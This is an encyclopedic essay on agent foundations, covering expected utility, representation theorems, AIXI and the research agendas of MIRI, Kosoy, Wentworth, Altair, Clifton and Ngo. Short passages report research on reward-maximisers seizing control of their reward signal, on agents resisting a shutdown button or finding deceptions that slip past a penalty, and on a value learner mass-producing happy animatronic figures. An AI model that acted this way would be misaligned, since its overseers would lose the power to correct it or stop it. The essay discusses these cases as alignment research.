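# Agent foundations: the search for a theory of agents more general than Bayesian expected utility

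## The Bayesian expected-utility agent

Agent foundations is theoretical research into what an agent is and what mathematics can prove about one. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on what it believes and wants, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a firm. The research began among people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the ends their developers intend. It starts from an older model in economics, statistics and philosophy, in which an agent has probabilities for how the world might be and a utility function for how good each outcome would be. The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Researchers in agent foundations want a more general theory that also covers agents that have limited time to compute, exist inside the world they reason about,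 consist of parts, or change.

### Belief, utility and one decision

The probabilities in the model are degrees of belief, so a probability of 0.2 for rain today measures the agent's own confidence that it will rain. Weather records may justify that confidence, but two agents with different evidence can hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake. Degrees of belief must still obey the laws of probability, so the agent's confidence in rain and its confidence in no rain add up to 1.

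When the agent learns some piece of evidence $E$, its new confidence in a hypothesis $H$ becomes whatever its old confidence in $H$ was on the supposition that $E$. Philosophers call this conditionalisation. Bayes' rule is the formula for working it out:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

A hypothesis gains if it made the evidence more likely than the agent expected overall, and loses if it made the evidence less likely.

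Utility is a number assigned to an outcome, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. It need not correspond to money or pleasure, and even a perfectly unselfish agent can have a utility function. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates all this with someone going for a stroll who has to decide about an umbrella. With some invented utilities, the decision looks like this:

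| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable stroll (10) | miserable wet stroll (0) |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable stroll (7) | comfortable stroll (7) |

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 for rain. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and taking it has 7, so the umbrella stays at home. Then the agent looks out of the window and sees dark clouds. It believes that such clouds appear on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. The overall probability of clouds was therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and Bayes' rule puts the new probability of rain at 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. Leaving the umbrella is now worth only about 5.7. The agent takes it. (The switch comes at a probability of 0.3.)

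*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a version of this model for an agent that acts repeatedly, rather than making a single choice such as whether to take a stroll. The agent cannot directly see the state of the world. At each step, it predicts how its last action changed that state, receives a noisy observation, and conditions on it. The utility function now assigns a value to each whole history of the world. The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that specifies what to do after any sequence of actions and observations, to maximize expected utility.

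### Where the numbers come from

If the agent chose only between certain outcomes, the order of their utilities would be enough to determine its choices. Under uncertainty, the spacing matters too. Raising the utility of the stroll with an umbrella from 7 to 9, or lowering it to 1, keeps the three outcomes in the same order but changes what the agent does. At 9 it carries the umbrella even before it sees the clouds, and at 1 it leaves the umbrella at home even after seeing them.

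Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring the spacing with gambles. An experimenter offers the agent either the comfortable stroll for certain or a lottery between the very comfortable stroll and the miserable one, and varies the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the lottery gives a 70% chance of the very comfortable stroll, the comfortable one is 70% of the way up the scale. The end points of 0 and 10 are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, because replacing $u$ by $au + b$, with $a$ positive, doesn't change any decision.

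This procedure assumes that the agent values a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what it takes for that to be true. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and it uses four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or counts them as exactly equal.
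- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

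An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility, $\sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

In outline, the proof starts by setting the utility of the best outcome to 1 and that of the worst to 0. By continuity, every other outcome $O$ is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and $u(O)$ is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, the agent is indifferent between any lottery and the one made by replacing each prize with its matching gamble. The new lottery has only two prizes, and the overall chance of the better one is the sum above. The agent prefers a bigger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by that sum. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a ranking exists.

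The axioms are stronger than they look. Take continuity: many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, though as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has a better-known problem, which the economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953. One version uses a hundred numbered tickets and a single draw. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars whatever the ticket, and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the other 66. The second choice is identical except that those 66 tickets now pay nothing under either option. Many people take the sure money the first time and the gamble the second. No utility function fits both answers, since the first requires

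$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires the opposite. Some decision theorists conclude that these people are being irrational, others that independence is too strong.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as in a casino. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has no such numbers, because even with good weather records, she must judge how well they apply to that day. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers her case. Savage began with preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world, and derived both a utility function and a unique probability function from axioms on those preferences. He inferred beliefs from preferences between bets. For example, an agent that would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails must think heads more likely. The derivation requires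 the agent to have preferences over every possible act, including ones nobody could perform, such as having a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

Savage's approach also works properly only if the states are independent of the acts. That is awkward for a smoker who is wondering whether to quit, since how long she lives depends partly on what she decides. Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 has no division between acts, states and outcomes. Everything the agent has attitudes towards is a proposition, and an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true, so the smoker can have a degree of belief that she will quit in the same way that she has one about rain. The desirability of a proposition $p$ is the average desirability of the different ways $p_i$ in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each is given $p$:

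$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p)$$

Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem in the 1960s. Its conclusion is weaker than Savage's, because the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable.

### What a representation theorem establishes

Results like these are representation theorems, which show that preferences with a certain structure can be described as maximising some expected utility. The agent in the umbrella example used numbers to work out a choice, whereas here the mathematician starts with the preferences and constructs numbers to fit them. The proofs don't require the agent to store a utility function, apply Bayes' rule or multiply probabilities by utilities. A huge table of ready-made choices would also satisfy the axioms, provided the choices had the right pattern. Levine accordingly describes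 the conclusion of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as being that the preference relation "behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of a utility function".

How much this leaves out depends on what we mean by a preference. Many economists treat preferences as dispositions to choose, so a description that fits the choices may leave nothing out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, we can know that an agent fits the model and still know very little about how it makes decisions.

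Observed behaviour does not determine a single combination of beliefs and desires either. Someone who walks out under dark clouds without an umbrella may think rain is unlikely, or may not much mind getting wet. Levine notes that the same behaviour is generally consistent with many pairings of a world model and a goal. Savage's theorem does yield a unique probability function, but it requires preferences over all imaginable acts and assumes that an outcome is equally good in whichever state it occurs. Watching what an agent actually does reveals neither the full set of preferences nor whether that assumption holds.

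The theory also leaves some freedom in how outcomes are described. If getting nothing when 2,400 dollars was available for certain counts as a different outcome from just getting nothing, then the people in Allais's example satisfy independence. With enough of this freedom, a modeller could make almost any behaviour fit, and critics have objected that the theory then rules nothing out. The usual reply is that only some differences between outcomes can be allowed to count, but there is no agreed list of which ones.

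The axioms put very few limits on the probabilities an agent starts with. Two agents can both satisfy the axioms and begin with very different expectations about the same world. Anyone who wants to specify an agent fully therefore has to choose its initial probabilities.

### AIXI, the model without limits on computation

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that combines the expected-utility framework with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. AIXI is roughly a Bayesian expected-utility agent with unlimited computing power and no advance knowledge of its surroundings.

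AIXI interacts with its environment in turns. On each turn it outputs an action and receives an observation together with a reward, which is a number. It aims for the largest total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, so the reward signal does the job that utility did in the umbrella example. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs, and it considers every computable environment there is. To each environment $\nu$ it gives a starting weight $w_\nu$ that shrinks exponentially with the length of the shortest program for it, so that each additional bit of program costs about half the weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the resulting prediction as a mixture:

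$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$$

Here $a_{<t}$ stands for the actions before turn $t$, $e_{<t}$ for the resulting observations and rewards, and $\nu(\cdot)$ for their probability in environment $\nu$ given those actions. The agent learns by ordinary conditionalisation, which shifts weight in the mixture away from environments that predicted badly until those that predicted well dominate.

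To choose an action, AIXI searches the whole tree of possible futures. It assumes it will take the best available action at each of its turns, and it uses the mixture to average over the environment's possible responses. With only two actions and two possible responses per turn, looking ten turns ahead produces about a million branches. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore because, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains, an experiment that is likely to increase later reward already has a high expected reward. The agent stops experimenting once it is sure enough about its environment.

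AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's own starting weights. In any particular environment, another agent may well do better, if only because it started with the right beliefs. Researchers had also conjectured that AIXI would eventually learn to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how this proved false, because under some legitimate choices of starting weights AIXI never learns to do so.

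No one can build AIXI, because no program can carry out its calculation. Leike and Hutter also proved the stronger result that AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, is not even limit computable: no program that keeps revising its answer is guaranteed to settle eventually on AIXI's action. One reason is that there is no reliable way to tell whether two actions have exactly the same value. The other is a technical feature of how Hutter defined value over an infinite future. Leike and Hutter repaired the definition and required only that an action's value be close to the best possible. A program can converge on an action for that version, but it would be far too slow to be practical, though much cruder approximations have played Pac-Man.

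### The name, and the choice of starting point

The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Its technical agenda of December 2014, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, was first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The phrase was in public use by March 2015, when MIRI opened a website for technical discussion of the agenda's problems (*introducing intelligent agent foundations forum*, 2015). In July 2016 the institute added "Agent Foundations" to the agenda's title. An update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains that this was to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, which was to take up about half of the researchers' time. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein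 (2014) used chess to explain why they started from expected utility and AIXI. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but they argued that without the idea of it, it would be hard to say what a practical chess program approximates or why its shortcuts should be trusted. They wanted an equivalent for general intelligence, and Solomonoff's and Hutter's work was an early attempt at one. According to *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 article in *Communications of the ACM*, AIXI was also the first model of intelligent behaviour across many domains that was precise enough to support proofs about whole classes of future agents. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had already used agents of this type in 2011 to show that several kinds of reward-maximiser would seize control of their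 own reward signal. Soares and Fallenstein considered the model incomplete, mainly because AIXI is outside the world it acts on and interacts with it only through its inputs and outputs.

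## What the research agendas say they are looking for

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda was the first of several for a theory of agents. Jesse Clifton, Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth, Alex Altair and Richard Ngo have each published one since. Some of these researchers mainly want to know how an ideal agent should reason, some want a way to tell which physical systems are agents, and some want designs for agents that would be safe to run. Any of these could be called a characterisation of agents, and Altair distinguishes them in a footnote to *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023).

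### Three questions about a bacterium

*Escherichia coli* finds food by a simple rule. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If the concentration of nutrients has been rising over the last few seconds, it waits longer before the next tumble, so on average it drifts towards the food.

A theory of ideal reasoning would tell us how anything in the bacterium's position ought to search, given starting probabilities for where the food is and a utility for each amount eaten. It would apply equally to a robot of the same size, and it could be complete without settling whether the actual bacterium has any beliefs or goals. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asks about the actual bacterium in *The Plan* (2021), where the open questions include whether *E. coli* is an agent, whether it has a model of the world and a utility function,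 and what those are if it has them. Even if it is an agent and has both, it would still be a poor reasoner, with a memory a few seconds long. We also wouldn't know whether it was safe. Most strains of *E. coli* live harmlessly in the gut and a few cause severe food poisoning, but the dangerous strains that swim follow the same kind of rule as the harmless ones.

AIXI is an ideal reasoner by at least one standard, but no physical system could implement it, and Ring and Orseau's results on reward-maximisers of that type suggest it would be unsafe.

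### How an ideal agent should reason

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that developers of an AI system smarter than people would have to create an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specify goals worth pursuing, and ensure that the agent cooperates while they correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein gave most space to reliability because they thought it offered the most questions that people could work on straight away. They were looking for an architecture that "can at least be aligned with some end goal".

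Soares and Fallenstein worried that testing would not be enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary algorithm meant to make an oscillator. The circuit it found used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found this solution on a simulated board with only the parts that seemed relevant. A superintelligent system might find much stranger solutions, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand in advance why it would behave well outside the test environment. A developer would need a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. They gave theorists the job of stating the problem, since that can be done before there is a system to explain.

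Soares and Fallenstein treat an ideal agent as a specification, like Shannon's perfect chess player. They recalled an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a purported chess-playing automaton. Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas nothing on the board determines an opponent's reply. Shannon's tree of possible moves answers that objection, but the idea seems obvious only in hindsight. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar ideas for four topics: how an agent learns about a world that contains it, how it identifies the best action available, how it reasons about consequences it hasn't had time to work out, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent can't check what such a successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be more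 intelligent.

They picked these topics because people could make progress on them at once, few others were working on them, and it would be risky to leave them to AI systems. They excluded program verification, for instance, as important but already crowded. They also wanted topics that would help with aligned systems in particular, and expected the objection that a good theory of decisions might help people build intelligent systems of any kind. They answered that developers might reach superintelligence with heuristics they barely understood, but would probably be unable to align what they had built. The first part of this answer looks right so far, since today's most capable AI systems came out of machine learning, with little help from any theory of ideal agents. Researchers still dispute whether aligning them requires such a theory.

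*Foundations of rational agency* is the theoretical part of an agenda on cooperation and conflict that Clifton wrote in 2019 for the Effective Altruism Foundation's research group, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Clifton wants to know how ideal agents should deal with each other. He asks what decision theory should recommend to agents with limited computing power, and how an agent should account for links between its own decisions and other agents' when neither causes the other.

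Such links can matter a good deal. In a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983, twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply C or D without consulting anyone. A reply of C gives each of the other nineteen 2 dollars, and a reply of D gives the sender 5 dollars, whatever the others do. Each person therefore earns more by replying D. But if all twenty reason this way, they get 5 dollars each, when they would have got 38 each if all had replied C. AI systems with similar source code might face the same problem. Limits on computing power complicate matters further. An agent can sometimes gain by committing to a policy, for example to become harder to exploit, but it may hesitate if it suspects that its model of the situation is wrong.

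Clifton hoped that a clearer theory of cases like these would help make powerful AI systems cooperate. He acknowledged that the formal tools might be of limited use for understanding the systems people actually build, such as black-box machine learning systems. That is a large concession, because people went on to build systems of that kind.

Kosoy starts from AIXI and, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, by which she means systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to make and carry out plans. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that offers projects on her agenda, describes these agents in *Agent Foundations* as "computationally bounded (approximately) rational". Kosoy wants an ideal that a real machine could approach, with proofs of what such an agent can learn and how quickly, even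 when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. She doesn't count the reliance on expected utility among AIXI's problems, but she would depart from it if an alternative were demonstrably better or if some very concrete problem couldn't be solved without one.

### Which systems are agents

Kosoy also wants a theory for determining whether a system is an agent, and what kind, without assuming a particular utility function beforehand. An AI system could use it to learn what people value by treating them as agents. Researchers could also use it to study how agents arise by accident, through evolution or inside an AI system during training.

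Any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so even a stone maximises some utility function by lying still. A useful definition of an agent has to exclude the stone but include agents that make mistakes. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward under AIXI's starting weights. Kosoy objects that the score depends on the arbitrary choice of programming language used to measure program length. The score also measures success only at collecting reward, so an agent with a different goal could score badly however competent it was.

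Recognising agents is central for Wentworth. He wants one theory for people, cats, bacteria, organisations, markets and machine-learning systems, and a procedure that would find any agents in a physical system and work out what they are optimising for. In 2021 he criticised MIRI for treating recognition as secondary to design. Some of MIRI's decision theories concerned agents that choose by proving things about programs, and he wrote that nobody would pick those theories to understand how *E. coli* decides. He made a similar complaint about MIRI's work on "tiling" agents, which make copies of themselves. MIRI's researchers had treated tiling as a problem about proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw it as the start of a model of evolution, and suggested adding small copying errors and comparing the results with real organisms. He expected the more general theory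 to be more useful, and also easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning supply plenty of data.

The criticism fairly describes what MIRI had done. But MIRI's researchers wanted to know how an AI system could keep its goals while rewriting itself, and studying a bacterium would not provide guarantees about that. A theory that covered every agent in nature might still explain little about a particular AI design.

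Wentworth's *The Plan* (2023) has a more exact version of the bacterium problem. He imagines a function that would take a detailed physics simulation as input and report whether anything in it reliably makes copies of itself, and where. The copies need not match atom for atom, and he estimates that something like 80% of the problem is defining what makes one thing a copy of another. That definition depends on which details to ignore, which is one reason he turned to what he calls natural abstraction, the question of which features of an environment many different minds, trained or evolved in it, would come to use as concepts.

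His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion, so after a short time almost nothing an observer knew about individual molecules helps to predict the gas. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. A person, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to predict the gas from these three quantities. If agents or copies were also natural abstractions in this sense, there would be a fact about where they are that didn't depend on who was looking.

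In 2021 Wentworth expected the field to settle on its basic questions and tools within about five years. His 2025 update to *The Plan* is more tentative. He regards his mathematics of shared summaries, which he calls natural latents, as a major foothold. It partly explains which information matters at a distance, but not the laws that relate the resulting quantities, such as those for gases or electrical circuits. He writes that how a neural network represents the structure of its environment is even less well understood. He describes the search for the next foothold as wide open.

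Altair starts with optimisation and hopes to get from there to agents. He uses the word "optimisation" to mean steering a system into a small region of its possible states. His test cases include a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, a gas at equilibrium, biological evolution and human beings. A good definition should make it possible to determine which of these involve optimisation, and how much. He then wants to prove that an optimiser that succeeds in many different worlds must be something like an agent, with a model of which world it is in. He uses AIXI for comparison, but wants to model the agent as part of the system it is changing.

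In 2025 Ngo, who had left OpenAI to do independent research, called for a theory of intelligent agency that would cover both how agents understand the world and how they influence it. He wants the theory to apply at every scale, including the conflicting parts of a person's mind, the person, a company and a country. Expected utility theory gives an agent a single set of goals, but Ngo thinks a theory for all scales has to describe agents whose parts compete and bargain. This takes him further from expected utility theory than Kosoy wants to go. His proposal is about what agents are and doesn't include a procedure for making an AI system safe.

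### From theory to a safe design

An agent that reasons well can still be dangerous, so Soares and Fallenstein also listed problems of safe design. One is to find preferences under which an agent will shut down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Most preferences don't have this property, since an agent can usually do more for its goals by continuing to run. They thought a penalty for deceiving the programmers would not fix this, because the agent could look for deceptions that fell outside the penalty's definition.

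Soares and Fallenstein also consider how to teach a system human values by example. If the examples label happy people as good, the system might learn to value anything human-shaped that looks happy, and start manufacturing simple animatronic figures. They wanted a system that would notice what its examples had left open, such as whether the human-shaped things have to be human, and ask. Better reasoning alone wouldn't produce this behavior. They pointed out that people use contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

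Kosoy's approach to safety is to develop a mathematical theory of agents that researchers could use to prove that a design is aligned within some model. The remaining doubt would be about whether the model's assumptions hold. Similarly, a provably secure cryptographic protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is easy to guess. Kosoy thinks the theory would also improve informal reasoning, just as engineers who understand heat, work and entropy can reason better about engines even without calculating anything.

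She also argues that every part of the theory is necessary. If we don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI system that lacks it is probably too limited to protect humanity from other, unaligned systems. A system that has it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and developers are likely to miss it when they don't understand such a large feature of the system. The argument depends on alignment being unusually unforgiving. Engineers have often made things reliable without fully understanding how they work, and someone who expects AI systems to be similar will not accept that a system with a poorly understood feature is probably unaligned.

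Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave, not to build a provably safe AI system. With a good definition of an optimiser, evaluators could check whether a machine-learning system contains one. He would also like a theory of powerful optimisers with a limited domain. He compares optimisation to potential energy, which can do a lot of damage but that engineers know how to contain.

Wentworth originally planned to clear up the confusions about agency and then build an AI system that learns human values and optimises for them. He put the chance of this working in time at better than even. By 2023, the usual version of the plan was for developers to look through a trained AI system's internal concepts for a good target, then write that target into whatever part of the system directs its search for plans. This would require a reliable translation between the system's concepts and ours,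 which Wentworth thinks nobody can provide without understanding abstraction.

One reader of the 2025 update objected that concepts like love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind. If so, an AI system might never form them, and developers couldn't find them there. The gas example doesn't resolve this objection, because the physics of a gas determines which quantities matter. We don't know whether anything similar is true of human values.

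### Who does the work

Agent foundations is no longer a priority at MIRI, the institute that named it. By MIRI's account, it was a main focus from 2013, and new alignment projects that involved much more engineering took over in the years 2017 to 2020. At the start of 2024, MIRI made policy and public communication its top priority. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

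In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, now doubted that its work would produce significant results soon enough, given how quickly AI was advancing. MIRI's managers considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funds, but decided it was better to part ways.

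A commenter on the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would stop supporting research that could use the extra time. Someone on MIRI's side replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations.

Abram Demski, who was on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. The discussions that led to the team's closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had set up a page where people could fund his work directly, though he didn't expect it to become his main source of income.

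Since then, individuals and small groups have carried on the work. Altair, who had been working alone since 2022, later set up a research group called Dovetail. In March 2025 the organisation Iliad held a small conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. Kosoy reports that her agenda has more problems ready to work on than competent researchers to work on them, and that this shortage holds it back. Clifton has left the Center on Long-Term Risk. In the discussion under *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, one commenter credited his agenda with laying the groundwork for years of research.

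Not everyone in the field thinks agent foundations should be the first priority for new recruits. Altair wrote in 2023 that one more person would probably do more good by helping to slow down AI development than by joining him. He kept working on agent foundations because he was best at theory.

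## What expected utility theory delivers, and what the programme wants to keep

Kosoy would depart from expected utility only for something demonstrably better, while Ngo is more willing to replace it. Either way, a new theory has to compare well with the old one. Besides protecting an agent from some kinds of sure loss, expected utility theory has at least seven benefits that alignment researchers use. Several are theorems with very short proofs. All of them rest on assumptions that some real agents violate, so a more general theory would have to recover most or all of these benefits from weaker assumptions.

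### Predicting choices from a few numbers

There are infinitely many lotteries over $n$ outcomes, but if an agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, $n-2$ numbers are enough to predict its choices among them. We set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and that of the worst to 0, and the numbers are the utilities of the remaining outcomes. The umbrella example has three outcomes, so we need only the utility of the comfortable stroll, which is 0.7. Suppose the agent now faces a choice it has never faced before, between two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of the very comfortable stroll or the miserable one. The second gives a 60% chance of the comfortable stroll and a 40% chance of the miserable one. The first has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the agent will choose the first.

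Describing the agent by its beliefs and utilities also takes less space than listing its behaviour. If the agent checks ten weather signs before going out, each present or absent, a table of what it does in every case has 1,024 rows. If the signs are independent of each other once we know whether it will rain, we can generate the whole table from 22 numbers: the agent's starting probability of rain, two likelihoods for each sign and the utility of carrying an umbrella. If someone swaps the umbrella for a more comfortable raincoat, we can predict what the agent will do in all 1,024 cases by changing only the utility.

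Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in 2000 that the rewards behind behaviour are worth studying partly because a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a list of what the agent does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes this passage, along with a favourable assessment of the method in self-driving cars, where engineers infer a cost or reward function from expert drivers and use it to steer the car on roads it hasn't seen.

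A description of an agent's goals and beliefs isn't always shorter than a description of its behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that for any deterministic pattern of behaviour, some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal behaviour. In one such combination, the agent believes that if it ever did anything other than what it actually does, it would lose all hope of success. That explanation is as long as the behaviour itself, and we can't write it down until we already know everything the agent would do. So the benefit depends on the agent having goals and beliefs that are simpler than its behaviour and that stay the same from one situation to the next. Soares and Fallenstein need descriptions like that because they want to predict how a system will behave outside its test environment.

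### Separate beliefs and goals

An expected-utility maximiser picks the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $s$ ranges over the possible states of the world. The probabilities and the utilities are separate factors, so we can replace one and leave the other alone.

Levine illustrates why this matters with a delivery drone. The drone's goal determines whether it carries pizzas or bombs. But even a drone with a harmless goal will leave the pizza in the middle of traffic if its map labels a highway as the customer's address. The repair should correct the map and leave the goal as it is. If the map and the goal could not be separated, correcting the map might also change what the drone was trying to do.

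The separation also makes it easy to state the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. In the formula above, any $u$ can go with any $P$, and improving $P$ does not improve $u$. A highly intelligent system whose goal is to compute digits of pi would get better at computing them, and would have no reason to conclude that the goal was silly.

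Wentworth's plan to have developers write a good target into a trained system requires the system to have a separate part for the target, and it requires that changing the target leave the system's knowledge intact. No representation theorem guarantees either condition.

Some theories blur the line between beliefs and goals. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent's goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. An agent whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. Levine shows that we can translate part of this theory into expected utility by setting the utility of an observation to the logarithm of its probability under the goal distribution. The goal distribution still has to be distinct from the agent's predictions, because an agent that only wanted its predictions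 to come true could settle in a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens.

McGregor and colleagues found a subtler way for an agent's goal to mix with its beliefs. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. Its first move succeeds 90% of the time, which leads to environment X, and otherwise fails, which leads to environment Y. The agent can't tell which has happened. Its second move succeeds only if it takes action A in X or action B in Y. It should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. To someone who sees only its behaviour from then on, it seems certain of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always describe an optimal agent of this type as updating by Bayes' rule, provided it conditions on not having succeeded yet as well as on what it observed. The beliefs we attribute to it then partly reflect its goal. Savage's theorem keeps beliefs and goals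 separate partly by assuming that an outcome is equally good in whichever state it occurs.

### A limit on the cost of learning

The third benefit concerns prediction. Suppose that a predictor gives probability $p$ to what then happens. Its log loss is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 0 for a confident correct prediction, 1 for a probability of a half and 2 for a quarter. A Bayesian mixture $\xi$ averages the predictions of many hypotheses $\nu$, each with a prior weight $w_\nu$. Since all the terms are positive, the sum is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis $\mu$ in the mixture and every sequence of observations $x_{1:n}$,

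$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n})$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x_{1:n})} + \log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss over all $n$ observations. It exceeds the total loss of $\mu$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$, which doesn't grow with $n$. For example, if $\mu$ has a prior weight of 1/1024, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits more than that of $\mu$.

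For example, suppose the mixture gives weight 1/1024 to the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads and the rest to the hypothesis that it is fair. Suppose also that the coin lands heads every time. After ten tosses the mixture has lost about 9 bits and gives the two hypotheses about equal weight. After twenty it gives 99.9% of the weight to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, and its total loss is just under 10 bits, where it will stay. A predictor that used only the fair-coin hypothesis would have lost 20 bits by then, and would lose another bit with each toss.

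Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which AIXI uses, includes every computable hypothesis and gives less weight to longer programs. Learning a hypothesis that takes a thousand bits to write down adds at most roughly a thousand bits to the total expected loss. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that this bound is constant, so the expected extra loss per observation tends to zero. Over a million observations, it averages at most about a thousandth of a bit.

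Similar results hold for other kinds of loss. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* considers a predictor that incurs whatever loss results from its choice, such as getting wet. It shows that the total expected loss of choices based on the mixture stays close to that of choices based on the true probabilities, and that no other predictor can have a significantly better guarantee. His *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* also gives a rate at which the mixture's predictions approach the true ones.

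The log-loss bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true. But it only compares the mixture with the hypotheses in it, so it guarantees little if they all predict badly. Hutter's results about the true probabilities need realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true.

An agent can also predict well and still act badly. If it is convinced that opening a certain door would kill it, it will never open the door. It may predict everything it sees perfectly and never find out that there was a fortune behind the door. AIXI can fail to learn to act optimally in this way if it starts with an unlucky choice of prior.

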